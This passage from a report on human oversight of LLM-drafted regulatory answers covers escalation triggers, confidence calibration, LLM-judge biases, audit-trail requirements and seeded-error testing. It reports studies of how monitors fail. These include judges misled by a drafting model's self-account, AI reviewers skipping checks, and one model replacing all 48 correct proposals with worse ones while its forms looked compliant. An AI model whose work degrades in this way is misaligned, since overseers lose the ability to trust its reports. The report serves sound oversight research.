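| An LLM judge's flag | A second model checks the draft against its sources | Probably for the sentence about English, but not for the missing warning |

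Only the first trigger would certainly have worked. It sends the specialist the answers in which an error would do the most harm, without trying to detect errors. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) sorts medical uses of LLM judges in a similar way, from research with no direct effect on patients up to decisions about their care. However, this trigger can select too many answers for the specialist to review. If 100 of the 300 daily answers concern warnings, the specialist still needs another trigger to choose among them.

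Novelty is a good reason to escalate a case, provided that something other than the model detects it. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, cites evidence that a model's assessment of its own answers gets worse on unfamiliar inputs, where the company would need it most. Möller (2026) describes a safer method in *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites*. His software keeps a list of selected legal and medical changes and sends pages on those topics for a source check, because a web page and the model reviewing it can contain the same outdated information. The drug company could similarly escalate every answer about Country B's cartons from the day the agency announces a new guideline until the curator has updated the corpus.

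The search software should likewise check whether sources are missing, since models often answer without them. When sources conflict, the expert may have to choose between interpretations rather than correct an error. Bassan, Amberg and colleagues (2026) point out in *A pragmatic workflow for integrating large language models into toxicological risk assessment* that toxicologists can reach different but defensible conclusions from the same evidence.

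### Answering only above a threshold

In selective prediction, a system answers only when it is likely to be right and flags everything else for a person, as Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to a 1970 paper by Chow on when a classifier should refuse to decide, given the consequences of an error and of a refusal.

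*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) sets out the usual form. Each output x gets an uncertainty score s(x), and the system releases the output if the score is no higher than a threshold τ. Two numbers describe the result:

coverage = share of outputs with s(x) ≤ τ

selective risk = share of those released outputs that are wrong

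Suppose an assistant writes 10,000 answers and 300 are defective. The company escalates the 800 with the highest uncertainty scores, and these contain 180 of the defects. Coverage is 92%, and the risk among the released answers falls from 3% to 1.3% (120 of 9,200). A stricter threshold would escalate more answers and probably lower the risk further. But if the score were no better than chance, the 800 would contain about 24 defects and the risk would stay at 3%.

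How well a confidence score works depends on the questions. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested small models that verified their own answers. On one set of questions, the 80% of a Qwen model's answers that ranked highest on self-verification had an error rate of 27.1%, compared with 36.9% when ranked by average log-likelihood, a measure of how probable the model found its own text. On a second set, self-verification lowered the error rate only from 44.4% to 39.5%, and another simple probability measure did better. A company therefore has to measure, on its own questions, how the error rate changes with the share of answers it accepts.

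A fair comparison of products also requires equal coverage, meaning that each product answers the same share of questions. A supplier whose assistant declines half of all questions can easily report fewer errors than one whose assistant declines a tenth. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) therefore adjusts the threshold until both systems answer the same share, then compares their error rates. That comparison doesn't cover what happens after a case reaches a person. *READY or Not* (2026), on software agents in companies, evaluates the whole path, including how reliably the human reviewer handles escalated cases and what that costs.

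### How informative is a model's confidence?

Confidence is calibrated if answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. Escalation can work without calibrated confidence as long as wrong answers usually get lower scores than right ones, because the company can then find a suitable threshold by testing.

Some recent models meet this weaker standard on hard problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 unsolved geometry conjectures that it estimated it had at least an even chance of settling, and give a probability for each. It then attempted the 87 that remained after an audit. Its estimates separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.714, which is well above the 0.5 expected by chance, but they were far from reliable.

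On other tasks, a model's confidence is almost no help in predicting whether its answer is right. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether six frontier models could identify a young author's answer. For five of them, stated confidence either had no useful relation to accuracy or tended to be higher when the answer was wrong. Average confidence differed reliably between models, so a company that routed answers by comparing scores from two models might mostly be sorting them by which model wrote them.

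*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) compares models' stated confidence with their accuracy on a quiz about charts. GPT-5.6 Sol stated an average confidence of 97.9 out of 100 and got 97.1% of the answers right. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated an average of 97.8 but got 84.3% right. If only answers with a stated confidence below 95 went to an expert, that threshold might work for the first model but could let many errors through from the second.

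Buying the newest or most accurate model doesn't guarantee the best calibration. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) put 200 questions to 15 models and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated and that newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. Larger models and more reasoning generally improved calibration, and two models did better than the human tester.

Part of the problem may be how models express confidence. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' internal activity contains well-calibrated information about their accuracy, but that the confidence they state is almost unrelated to it. The researchers improved calibration by reading this signal and steering the stated score to match. A company that uses a model through a supplier's website usually can't do this, although the supplier might be able to.

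How a model searches can be more informative than its stated confidence. Sánchez also gave six models 41 questions about invented financial documents, three times each. Adding irrelevant documents to a folder that held only the necessary ones reduced accuracy by 4 to 18 percentage points. With the irrelevant documents included, GPT-5.6 Sol used up its search allowance on 20% of questions. It was right on 44% of those and 88% of the others, so an exhausted allowance would have been a useful trigger for expert review. The same trigger would have missed every error by Qwen 3.8-Max, which never ran out of searches and was wrong 26% of the time. Sánchez, who works for the company Toryx, cautions that several of his conclusions depend on the automated grader he used.

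### Errors that the model repeats

Asking the same question several times should expose a guess, because a model that is guessing will often give different answers. This check would have caught the three birthdays that a model invented for Kalai, but it would have missed the omitted driving warning. If the search returns the 2021 guideline each time, ten runs will each list only two warnings.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines a self-consistent error as a wrong answer whose meaning stays the same in every sample. It tests semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning and measures their spread. According to Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, semantic entropy detected inconsistent errors with an AUROC of 0.88 but scored 0.46 on self-consistent ones, slightly worse than guessing.

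Errors that persist across repeated runs are common in some small models. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that a small Llama model repeated about 12% of its hallucinations identically in all ten runs. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) looked only at errors to which small models had assigned a high probability, and found that more than 68% persisted through ten runs. In this setting, agreement between runs was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. A measure taken from the model's final layer did somewhat better, with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.73.

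Models that reason before answering make fewer errors, but the remaining errors may be harder to detect by asking the same question several times and comparing the answers. Althoubi switched reasoning on and off in two Qwen models and changed nothing else. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the larger model on one set of mathematics problems, the chance of a match rose from 30% to 49%. Althoubi doesn't conclude that reasoning makes the final result worse, because the models also struggled with far fewer problems when reasoning was on.

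He also found that changing a model's settings can reverse what a trigger indicates. In the smaller Qwen model, a high answer probability was associated with correct answers when reasoning was off and with errors when it was on. A company that changes this setting without retesting its threshold could end up sending its experts the answers that are more likely to be correct.

None of these measures uses evidence beyond what the model received. For the planner's question, searching the agency's website once for a newer guideline would be more useful than generating ten more answers from the old one.

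### LLM judges as a filter

A second model can act as a judge, reading every draft and flagging the doubtful ones for a person. Before relying on it, a company should ask who has checked its judgments. Li and colleagues reviewed 49 healthcare studies that used LLM judges. Thirteen involved no human experts, and the other 36 involved a median of three. Across all 49, 36 did no bias testing, and none tested whether the judge's scores stayed stable over time.

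The judges agreed well with people on structured documentation tasks (0.82 to 0.93) but much less on complex reasoning (0.47 to 0.71). Physicians often agreed with one another no better, so the lower figures don't necessarily mean the judges were poor. But even high agreement is weak evidence when the judge and the drafting model have learned from similar data, because both may miss the same errors. Most of the studies used judges from the GPT family. Li and colleagues recommend a judge from a different family than the drafting model and, for riskier uses, a panel of judges from several families.

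A judge can also err by rejecting sound work. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models judge restaurant recommendations that were supposed to meet every criterion in a request. Half of the recommendations broke one criterion, and the judge always had the reviews that showed this. They varied only the trace (the drafting model's account of how it had checked its work) and whether each review included its restaurant's name. They analysed 4,551 judgments.

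The judges caught 99% to 100% of the bad recommendations regardless of the claims in the trace. But when the reviews had no restaurant names, the false-alarm rate rose from 39% without a trace to 60% with a detailed one. Three of the five judges accounted for most of the increase. The worst, a Qwen model, went from rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to 96% with the most elaborate trace. Its average confidence was almost the same when it wrongly rejected a recommendation (94.4) as when it rightly accepted one (94.9). Adding the restaurant names reduced its false-alarm rate from 96% to 65%. The two Claude models changed much less.

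In this experiment, a longer account of checking gave susceptible judges more claims to doubt, whereas many companies would expect it to make a judge too trusting. The result may not extend to hidden errors, because every planted error was visible in the evidence. A missing carton warning is closer to the cases where omission detectors still fail to catch most defects.

More specific instructions might reduce both problems. Breeden's *Effective Generative AI Model Risk Management* proposes that staff in finance and insurance list assertions that should be true of any compliant message. A model checks each sampled message against the list and sends questionable ones to a person. For cartons, one assertion could be "Every cited guideline is in force on the release date." Checking specific assertions is probably better than asking whether an answer is "compliant", but it covers only the requirements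 someone has thought to list.

### Sorting 56,198 web pages

Möller's audit shows what filtering looks like on a large scale. German statutory health insurers publish more pages than their medical and legal specialists can keep checking. In May 2026, his software collected 56,198 pages from 84 websites and sorted them in stages:

1. Fixed rules looked for signs of medical, legal or editorial problems.
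2. A cheaper language model separated pages that needed a closer look from the rest.
3. A model examined 18,215 pages in depth, with relevant legal context in its instructions. The other 37,983 pages received a lower priority.
4. The in-depth review produced 35,998 records, each about a passage that might need attention. Software checked whether the quoted words appeared on the page, and found them for 31,347.
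5. The system sent 21,452 records to a queue for case review.

At ten minutes per record, that queue would take one specialist about 3,575 hours, or nearly two working years. The filter greatly reduced the work but still left more than most organisations could review. The size of the queue doesn't show how many errors the websites contain, because Möller reports no specialist verdicts on the records.

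The audit also can't show how many errors the filter missed. Möller drew 300 pages from the lower-priority group and had Gemini 3.1 Pro assess them. Gemini flagged 100, 58 as possibly needing review and 42 as more serious candidates. That rate can't be applied to all 37,983 lower-priority pages, because Möller deliberately chose groups in which problems were more likely. Only 30 of the 300 came from pages with generally weak signals, and Gemini flagged one of those.

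Even a random sample would not have been enough, because no person checked Gemini's verdicts. Some of the 100 flags may be false alarms, and some of the other 200 pages may contain errors. The true miss rate is the share of all defective pages that fall in the lower-priority group, so specialists would have to judge random samples from both groups to estimate it.

Möller also compared two models on 182 suspicious cases. The models agreed on 138 of them (75.8%, kappa 0.53). It is sensible to send the other 44 to a specialist, but agreement doesn't justify closing a case, since both models may rely on the same outdated rule. Möller runs a consultancy and keeps the software's rules and instructions private, so outsiders can't repeat the sorting.

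### When escalation beats checking everything

In the earlier example of 10,000 answers with 300 defects, if specialists spent four minutes on every answer and found 35% of the defects, they would need 667 hours. They would correct 105 answers and leave 195 defective. If they instead spent ten minutes on each of the 800 escalated answers, which contain 180 of the defects, and found 70% of those, they would need only 133 hours. They would correct 126 defects and miss 54. With the 120 defects that were never escalated, 174 would remain.

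Escalation leaves fewer defects here because the trigger caught 60% of the defects. The next table varies that percentage and keeps everything else the same, including the 133 hours.

| Defects that the trigger catches | Defects among the 800 | Corrected | Left after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% (a random choice) | 24 | 17 | 283 |
| 40% | 120 | 84 | 216 |
| 50% | 150 | 105 | 195 |
| 60% | 180 | 126 | 174 |
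| 80% | 240 | 168 | 132 |

The result reverses at 50%. In general, escalation leaves fewer defects if

trigger's detection rate × expert's detection rate > detection rate when checking everything

If a ten-minute review raised the experts' detection rate only to 50%, the trigger that selects outputs for review would have to catch more than 70% of the defects to beat quick checks of every output. On artificially altered clinical notes, the two best omission detectors caught 25% and 37% of omissions, so a company that relied on either one alone as its trigger would probably miss more omissions than it would with quick checks of every output.

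Escalation might still be worthwhile below the reversal point because it saves time. With a trigger that catches 40%, it leaves 21 more defects but saves 533 hours, or about 25 hours per extra defect. That would be reasonable if a typical error took less time than that to fix later, as a misquoted carton size might, but unacceptable if the error were a missing warning that could lead to someone being injured.

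The company could also use the saved hours for more escalations. In 667 hours, specialists could review 4,000 answers for ten minutes each. If the 4,000 most suspicious answers contained 240 of the defects, 132 would remain.

False alarms can quickly use up experts' time. At the average rates from the restaurant experiment, the judges would flag about 4,080 of these 10,000 answers if given no traces and 6,120 if given detailed ones. At ten minutes per flagged answer, using detailed traces would add about 340 hours of expert work and lead to the correction of roughly three more defects. A company should therefore test a judge on sound answers as well as defective ones, and try it without the drafting model's account of its own checking.

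### How a reviewer's expectations affect checking

The calculation so far treats the reviewers' effort as fixed, but reviewers who expect few errors may check less. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models this with an old formula from the theory of search. If it takes κ minutes on average to find an error that is present, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

1 − e^(−V/κ)

The invented detection rates above fit this curve fairly well. A 35% chance in four minutes implies a κ of about 9.3 minutes, which gives a 66% chance in ten minutes.

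Let q be the share of defective drafts, c the cost in minutes of an error that escapes, and R the cost of repairing one during review. The checking time that minimises total cost is then

V = κ × ln(q / q†), where q† = κ / (c − R)

Checking isn't worth the time if the defect rate q is below the threshold q†. Suppose an escaped error takes up ten more hours than a repaired one. For the 10,000 answers, q† is then about 1.5%. The formula gives about six minutes for an average answer, 25 minutes for an escalated answer (22.5% of these are defective) and no time for the rest (1.3% are defective). Under these assumptions, ten minutes per escalated answer is too little. Skipping the rest is safe only if sampling has confirmed that so few of them are defective.

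A reviewer who believes the escalated answers are ten times more reliable than they are would spend under four minutes on each instead of 25. In Lijo's model, overestimating a tool's reliability by a factor of ten is far worse than underestimating it by the same factor, provided the reviewer would still do some checking. The model also predicts that a better drafting tool won't reduce the errors that get through as long as its error rate stays above a threshold, q†, because well-informed reviewers will respond by checking less.

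Lijo tested part of this with AI reviewers, all Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each reviewed a short brief containing nine figures from company accounts and could look up the source lines. Under the instructions, each lookup counted as three minutes lost and each missed error as ten hours, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts were defective.

In the main comparison, 30% of the drafts contained a wrong figure. Reviewers who knew this let none through. Reviewers who were told the rate was 3% made 7.2 fewer lookups on average, and 22.5% of their briefs went out with a wrong figure. These errors got through because the reviewers didn't look up the lines that would have exposed them. Whenever a reviewer did look up such a line, it corrected the figure. A warning to treat the 3% as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 cases, the reviewer described the claim as unverified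 and then checked nothing.

These results come from one model that had explicit costs in its instructions, and Lijo states that they are not direct evidence about people. Human reviewers get tired, worry about blame and rarely know the error rate. The trial in which traffic-light ratings improved physicians' scores suggests that people also respond to information about reliability, but it didn't isolate the effect of checking time. It is still sensible to tell the drug company's specialists that more than a fifth of the answers escalated to them are defective. If they hear only that the assistant is right 97% of the time, they may expect to find very few defects.

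### An escalation ladder for the drug company

A trigger sends a case to someone, but the company also has to decide how long that person has to respond, what they may stop, and what happens if they are on holiday. The following escalation ladder is an invented design with illustrative deadlines.

| Step | Who acts | Deadline | Authority | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Labelling specialist for the country | Four working hours | Approve, correct or reject the answer | The case moves to step 2 and the answer stays on hold |
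| 2 | Head of labelling | One working day | Decide which rule applies and suspend a document from the corpus | The case moves to step 3 and the answer stays on hold |
| 3 | Head of quality or a named deputy | The same day | Stop an order or the release of cartons, and switch off the assistant for a topic | The cartons stay on hold and the assistant stays off for that topic |
| 4 | Curator and owner of the test questions | Two working days after the decision | Correct the corpus, reopen related answers and add a test | The old document stays suspended |

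The company would write real people's names in the second column, with a deputy for each, so that a case never waits in a shared mailbox.

Suppose the planner's question reaches step 1 because it concerns patient warnings. The specialist has already approved this answer, so sending it back to her without explanation might achieve little. The escalation should include the reason for it and the task: "Patient warning. Confirm on the agency's website which guideline applies to cartons released on 10 November." She finds the 2025 guideline, adds the driving warning and deletes the sentence about English.

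She can't suspend the 2021 guideline herself, so she passes that decision to the head of labelling. If the planner has already ordered cartons based on an earlier answer, the case also goes straight to the head of quality, who can stop them before release. The planner may explain that a delay will be expensive, but he can't release the answer himself or return the case to a lower level of review.

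Holding an unanswered case makes sense for cartons, where a delay usually costs money, but it could be dangerous for a patient who has described signs of a blood clot. A clinic's default should be to have a nurse phone the patient, or to send standard emergency advice that doctors have approved in advance. Breeden likewise argues that call-centre agents who are the fallback for an AI system must be trained and available at short notice. He also wants the organisation to set limits in advance at which it disconnects the system. For example, the drug company might switch off answers about a country after specialists reject three in a week.

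The escalation process also needs a rule for days when the triggers flag 60 answers and the specialist has time for 30. If she spends half as long on each, she will catch a smaller share of the errors, and nobody will notice. The head of labelling should decide which cases can wait, bring in a second specialist, or, where the law allows, release the least serious answers clearly labelled "not reviewed".

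A case should close only after step 4, because otherwise the next planner may receive the same wrong answer. Möller suggests that each record in his audit keep its original evidence status, its owner, the result of the source check, any specialist decision and the final outcome. The drug company could also record which corpus entry and test question changed as a result.

The company can also use closed cases to improve the triggers. If specialists find nothing wrong in 200 answers that the LLM judge flagged, the company should adjust the judge or stop using it as a trigger. If a planner discovers an error that no trigger caught, the head of labelling should identify the recorded fact that could have revealed it, such as the agency's announcement of the new guideline, and make that fact a trigger.

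## What records let an outsider reconstruct a review?

An outsider can reconstruct a review only from records made at the time. Even if the company has corrected the packaging planner's answer, an inspector who asks a year later how the driving warning went missing needs to see the original version, its sources and each step the specialist took. Together these records form the audit trail, a time-stamped history that nobody can alter without leaving a trace.

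### What the trail should hold for each answer

| Record | What an auditor can find out from it |
|---|---|
| The question | What did the person ask, and did they leave out anything important, such as a release date? |
| Model version and settings | Which model wrote the answer, and has the supplier changed it since? |
| Prompt version (the company's standing instructions to the model) | Did the instructions contribute to the error? |
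| Corpus version | Which documents could the search find that day, and which were marked as in force? |
| Passages retrieved, with any filters | Did the right rule reach the model? |
| Every draft, including discarded ones | What did the model write before a person changed it? |
| What the screen showed the reviewer | Could she have noticed the problem? |
| Sources she opened | Did she look at any evidence beyond the draft? |
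| Edits | What did the review change, and did it introduce an error? |
| Decision and reason | What did she conclude, and on what grounds? |
| Identity and qualification on that date | Was she competent and authorised to decide this question? |
| Time of each step | In what order did things happen, and was there time for a proper check? |

Software can capture nearly all of this automatically. The reviewer only has to make the decision and supply the reason.

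Published checklists document the model's work better than the reviewer's. *Building a Safe and Transparent Workflow* (Frutuoso, 2025) has clinical research teams keep the model version, prompts, retrieval settings, retrieved passages, source identifiers, time stamps and successive outputs. Two people sign off on critical claims, but the checklists have no entry for the sources those people opened.

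For escalated cases, the audit trail also needs to show what triggered the escalation and the route the case took. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, wants companies to show a named reviewer, that person's authority, the trigger for intervention, the escalation route and a record of what happened. It warns that an organisational chart is not evidence of oversight.

### Why the company has to keep the original answer

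An auditor can rerun an old input through most ordinary software and get the same result. But a language model may choose its tokens partly at random, so the same question can produce different text. Setting the temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero reduces the variation. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (Ali, 2026), an experiment with AI reviewers, cautions that even then the output may change with the model revision or the software that runs it. Ali stored every request and response behind the reported results, but not the exact revision of the model files.

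A rerun could mislead the auditor even if the model behaved identically. The drug company's curator corrected the corpus in January 2026, and the assistant now has a date filter, so a rerun would list three warnings for Country B. An auditor who had only this new draft and the approved answer might conclude that the specialist had deleted the driving warning.

### What the AI Act requires companies to log

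Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, these logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks, identifying substantial modifications, and monitoring the system once it is on the market and in use. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

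For a drafting system, the closest equivalents would be the session times, the corpus version, the question and the reviewer's name. But the article doesn't expressly require logging these, or the draft and the edits. A log entry might record only that the system produced an answer at 10:03, and nobody can reliably regenerate that answer. The article's general aim of traceability is therefore a good argument for storing the text, though a provider could dispute that the law requires it.

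The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to keep the automatic logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Banks and other financial institutions with governance duties under EU financial law keep these logs with the documents that law already requires. Providers must also keep the logs they control, under Articles 16 and 19 (Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces Article 16). If a bank uses a credit assessment tool on the supplier's servers, the supplier may hold most of the logs, so the bank's contract should guarantee access to them.

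These duties begin in December 2027 at the earliest and won't cover the labelling assistant, which is not high-risk. Six months would be too short for it anyway, because the company may have to defend a carton years after selling it. A retention policy isn't enough either. IAPP finds that mid-sized companies often can't prove that theirs covers a particular AI system, or that anyone knows how to retrieve the system's logs.

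### Electronic signatures under 21 CFR Part 11

Part 11 of Title 21 of the US Code of Federal Regulations sets the conditions under which the FDA trusts electronic records and signatures as much as paper ones. It applies to electronic records that FDA regulations require or that companies submit to the agency. It would cover the production records that Purolea wrote with AI agents if the firm kept them electronically. It might not cover an informal answer to a planner, unless that answer became part of a required record.

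The current text, in eCFR's *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997), includes these requirements:

- The system must keep a secure, computer-generated audit trail with the date and time of entries and actions that create, modify or delete records. Changes must not obscure earlier information.
- A signed record must show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, such as review or approval.
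- The signature must be linked to its record so that nobody can easily transfer it to another.
- The company must determine that users have the education, training and experience for their tasks.

The link between signature and record matters more when text can change. If the assistant generated a new answer each time someone opened it, the specialist's signature would appear under words she had never read. The company therefore has to freeze the approved text. If the draft is itself a required record, a "regenerate" button must not overwrite it.

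A company can comply with Part 11 without recording how a reviewer checked an answer. The audit-trail rule doesn't require the company to log when a reviewer opens a guideline, because opening one doesn't create, modify or delete a record. The signature rule doesn't prevent hasty approval either. A reviewer who signs many records in one session needs two identification components, such as a user name and password, only for the first. She could approve fifty answers in a few minutes, each with a compliant signature.

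### ALCOA+ and model-written text

Inspectors of medicines companies also judge records by a set of principles known as ALCOA. In its final guidance on data integrity in drug manufacturing, published in 2018, the FDA asks for data to be "attributable, legible, contemporaneously recorded, an original or true copy, and accurate", according to FDAnews' *FDA Releases Data Integrity Guidance in Q&A Format*. ALCOA+ adds complete, consistent, enduring and available. In *Large language models in healthcare quality management*, Knott, Krebs and Kerscher (2026) apply all nine principles to records that language models generate in clinical trials, and add version control for models and prompt templates.

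For the planner's answer, "attributable" means that an auditor can tell the model's words from the specialist's. "Original" rules out a regenerated draft, which is a new text, not a true copy of the old one. "Contemporaneous" rules out a reason the specialist writes the night before an inspection. The trail is "complete" only if it includes the drafts she discarded, because an earlier draft may have contained a warning missing from the final one.

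An accurate record of a wrong answer has to preserve the mistake. If the curator added the missing driving warning to the September text, the record would be false even though the answer in it would be correct.

Among the other, more familiar principles, "legible" means that the inspector can read the retrieved passages as text, not as vectors. "Consistent" means, among other things, that the time stamps follow the real order of events. "Enduring" and "available" mean that the company can still produce the record when someone questions the carton.

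### Two records of the same approval

Here is a complete record of the planner's answer, with invented details. "Attached" means that the full text is stored with the record.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | "Which warnings have to go on the outer carton in Country A and Country B?" Packaging planner, 16 September 2025, 10:02. No release date or tablet strength given; the assistant asked for neither |
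| Model | Supplier's release of 4 August 2025, temperature 0 |
| Prompt | Labelling instructions, version 7 (attached) |
| Corpus | Version of 15 September 2025. Country B's 2021 guideline listed as in force, no end date |
| Passages | Country A, current guideline, section 4.2; Country B, 2021 guideline, section 3.1 (attached). No date filter |
| Draft | One draft, 10:03. Three warnings for Country A and two for Country B, with citations; one sentence on English-only cartons in Country A, without a citation (attached) |
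| Screen | The draft and links to both sections. No validity dates |
| Opened | Country A, section 4.2, at 10:31; Country B, section 3.1, at 10:33; corpus search for "English" at 10:35 |
| Edit | Sentence on English-only cartons deleted at 10:37 |
| Decision | Approved with one correction at 10:38 |
| Reason | "Found no source for the English-only claim. Both lists match the cited sections." |
| Reviewer | L. Novak, labelling specialist, authorised for Countries A and B, last assessed March 2025 |
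| Use | Final text sent to the planner at 10:39 (attached) |
| Later entry | 12 January 2026: reopened. The 2021 guideline applies only to cartons released until 30 September 2025. Entries above unchanged |

An auditor can see that Novak compared both lists with their sources and removed an unsupported claim. The Country B source was about to lapse for new cartons, and her screen showed no warning. Country B had published its new guideline in June, so the company should ask why nobody had added it to the corpus by September.

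The poor record of the same approval is much shorter:

> Answer 4172, outer carton warnings, Countries A and B. Final text attached, without citations. Approved by L. Novak, 16 September 2025, 10:38. Comment: "Checked, OK."

This record has the name, time and meaning that Part 11 requires of a signature. But an auditor who found only two warnings for Country B could not tell whether the corpus lacked the new guideline, the search picked the wrong document, the model dropped a warning, or Novak deleted one. Each cause needs a different remedy, so the company might retrain Novak when it should have updated the corpus.

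The auditor also could not tell whether she opened any source, whether she was qualified to judge Country B's rules, or whether the planner had mentioned a release date. Nothing shows that the draft contained a false sentence, so there is no record of her good work either. When the curator searches for answers that cite the 2021 guideline, she won't find this one, so the planner may never learn that his cartons are wrong.

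### What a detailed log can't show

Time stamps are better at exposing a bad review than at confirming a good one. Cigna's average of 1.2 seconds per claim is too little time to read a patient's file. Novak's seven minutes don't prove she was paying attention, since she may have spent five of them on the phone. A reviewer may also open a document without reading it, while a specialist who checks a printed copy leaves no record in the software. If the company set a minimum reviewing time, some people would probably leave the page open longer.

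Required reasons tend to become stock phrases. A specialist who has to justify 30 approvals a day will soon start pasting in a phrase such as "Matches cited source". A narrower question, such as "On what date did you confirm that this guideline is in force, and where?", is harder to answer by rote, and an auditor can check the reply. Answering it still takes time, so the company should reserve it for model outputs where an outdated rule could do harm.

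Detailed logs also create privacy risks. Carton questions rarely involve patients, but a clinic that stores every draft reply creates a second archive of medical information. Knott and colleagues point out that EU law gives special protection even to administrative health data, and that an organisation must assess the data-protection impact before using a language model on such data. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs does not apply where data-protection law provides otherwise. A clinic therefore needs to justify how long it keeps the archive and strictly limit who can read it.

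Detailed logs also pose a risk to reviewers. A manager could use a record of every click to rank them by speed, much as Cigna's scorecards counted the cases each doctor cleared. Article 26 requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system that affects those workers. It doesn't limit the use of logs to judge staff, though other laws may. The drug company could record which sources a reviewer opened without recording keystrokes, and use records of named individuals only for audits and investigations. Otherwise reviewers may start opening every document briefly to look thorough.

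### Does a fuller record improve the decision?

Ali's experiment tested whether AI reviewers decide better when they have to write down more. Each reviewer saw a proposed choice among seven invented policies. A good choice was the policy with the lowest total loss to the group among those that satisfied a limit protecting one person. The reviewer returned a form with the relevant figures, a judgment on whether the proposal broke the limit, and a recommendation. Ali then added a field for the recommended policy's total loss, but gave the reviewer no new information, and compared results over 288 cases per model.

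| Model and measure | Shorter form | Longer form |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen: best policy chosen | 23 of 288 | 17 of 288 |
| Mistral: best policy chosen | 24 of 288 | 34 of 288 |
| Mistral: limit respected, all cases | 99.0% | 94.4% |
| Mistral: limit respected, proposal had broken it | 100% | 85.4% |

With the longer form, Mistral found the best policy more often but stayed within the limit less often, and Qwen found the best policy less often. Formatting failures may explain part of Mistral's decline in compliance with the limit. In 38 cases its longer reply failed the format check, so the software kept the original proposal, even if that proposal broke the limit. Ali cautions that the test can't separate these failures from the effect of a longer form.

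Another of Ali's tests let the reviewers retain, replace or escalate a proposal. Mistral copied every figure into its form correctly, yet it replaced all 48 proposals that were already right with worse ones. An auditor who checked only whether the figures matched their source would have found nothing wrong with those forms.

These results don't apply directly to people. Ali tested two small models, not human reviewers, on artificial tasks with known right answers. The models also had to write the form and the recommendation in a single reply, so an extra field could disrupt the recommendation. The software collects most of Novak's audit trail while she works. An extra question might make her look for a newer guideline, or it might only take up time and get a stock reply. To find out, the drug company would have to test the question in reviews of answers that contain known errors.

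## How can an organisation show that its review catches errors?

Novak's audit trail shows an inspector what she did with one answer, but not how many errors she misses in six months. To find out, the drug company has to plant known errors among the drafts she reviews and have another specialist recheck a random sample of the answers she approved. The software's existing count of her corrections can't replace either test.

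### Design, implementation and operating effectiveness

Auditors ask whether a control is well designed, whether it is in place, and whether it works over a period. A legal commentary published on Mondaq applies these questions to human review of AI.

Suppose the company's procedure only requires Novak to compare each warning with its citation. This procedure is poorly designed, because she could follow it perfectly and still miss the driving warning. A better procedure has her confirm on the agency's website that each guideline is in force, then compare the answer with the guideline's full list.

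An auditor can check that the better procedure is in place by watching Novak handle one answer and confirming that she can open the agency's site and reject a draft. But a good review during the auditor's visit doesn't show what happens on a Friday in August when 60 answers are waiting. Operating effectiveness means the control worked throughout the period, so the evidence has to cover the whole period.

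An organisation needs to know what share of errors its reviewers catch, as well as whether they completed the review, because a reviewer can complete every step and still miss an error. For some other controls, a record that the step took place is nearly enough. If payments above a limit need a second signature, for example, an auditor can count the payments that lack one.

### Why the correction rate misleads

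If reviewers never change a sound answer, then

correction rate = share of drafts that are defective × detection rate

Suppose Novak corrects 2% of drafts. Perhaps 2% are defective and she catches them all, or perhaps 10% are defective and she catches a fifth of them, which leaves 80 defective answers in every 1,000. A reviewer who misses every defect but needlessly changes 2% of the sound answers would also have a correction rate of about 2%.

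A count of corrections, even zero, doesn't show whether a reviewer carefully checked good drafts or stopped checking. In one part of the experiment by Lijo, an AI reviewer checked every line of 20 drafts and corrected nothing, because the drafts contained no errors. But when its instructions greatly understated the error rate, it looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews.

### Planting known errors

Seeded errors measure detection directly because the company knows how many it planted. If Novak catches 26 of 40, her estimated detection rate is 65%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 78%, so she may be missing anywhere from about 22% to 50% of such errors.

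An organisation should count a planted error as caught only if the reviewer corrects it or stops the answer, because several physicians in Biro and colleagues' simulation edited defective drafts without fixing the errors. *EduPanel* (2026), a study of AI assessments of teaching videos, used a looser measure, counting an error as caught if the expert disagreed with the output on a rating scale. By that measure, experts caught 44% of the planted errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the correct outputs.

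The choice of planted errors can change the result considerably. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to AI reviewers. The best system caught 71, and the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), detection generally rose as the planted errors became more blatant. These studies tested AI reviewers, but a company could probably also raise its human reviewers' scores by planting obvious false statements and few omissions. It should therefore report results by type of error and by difficulty.

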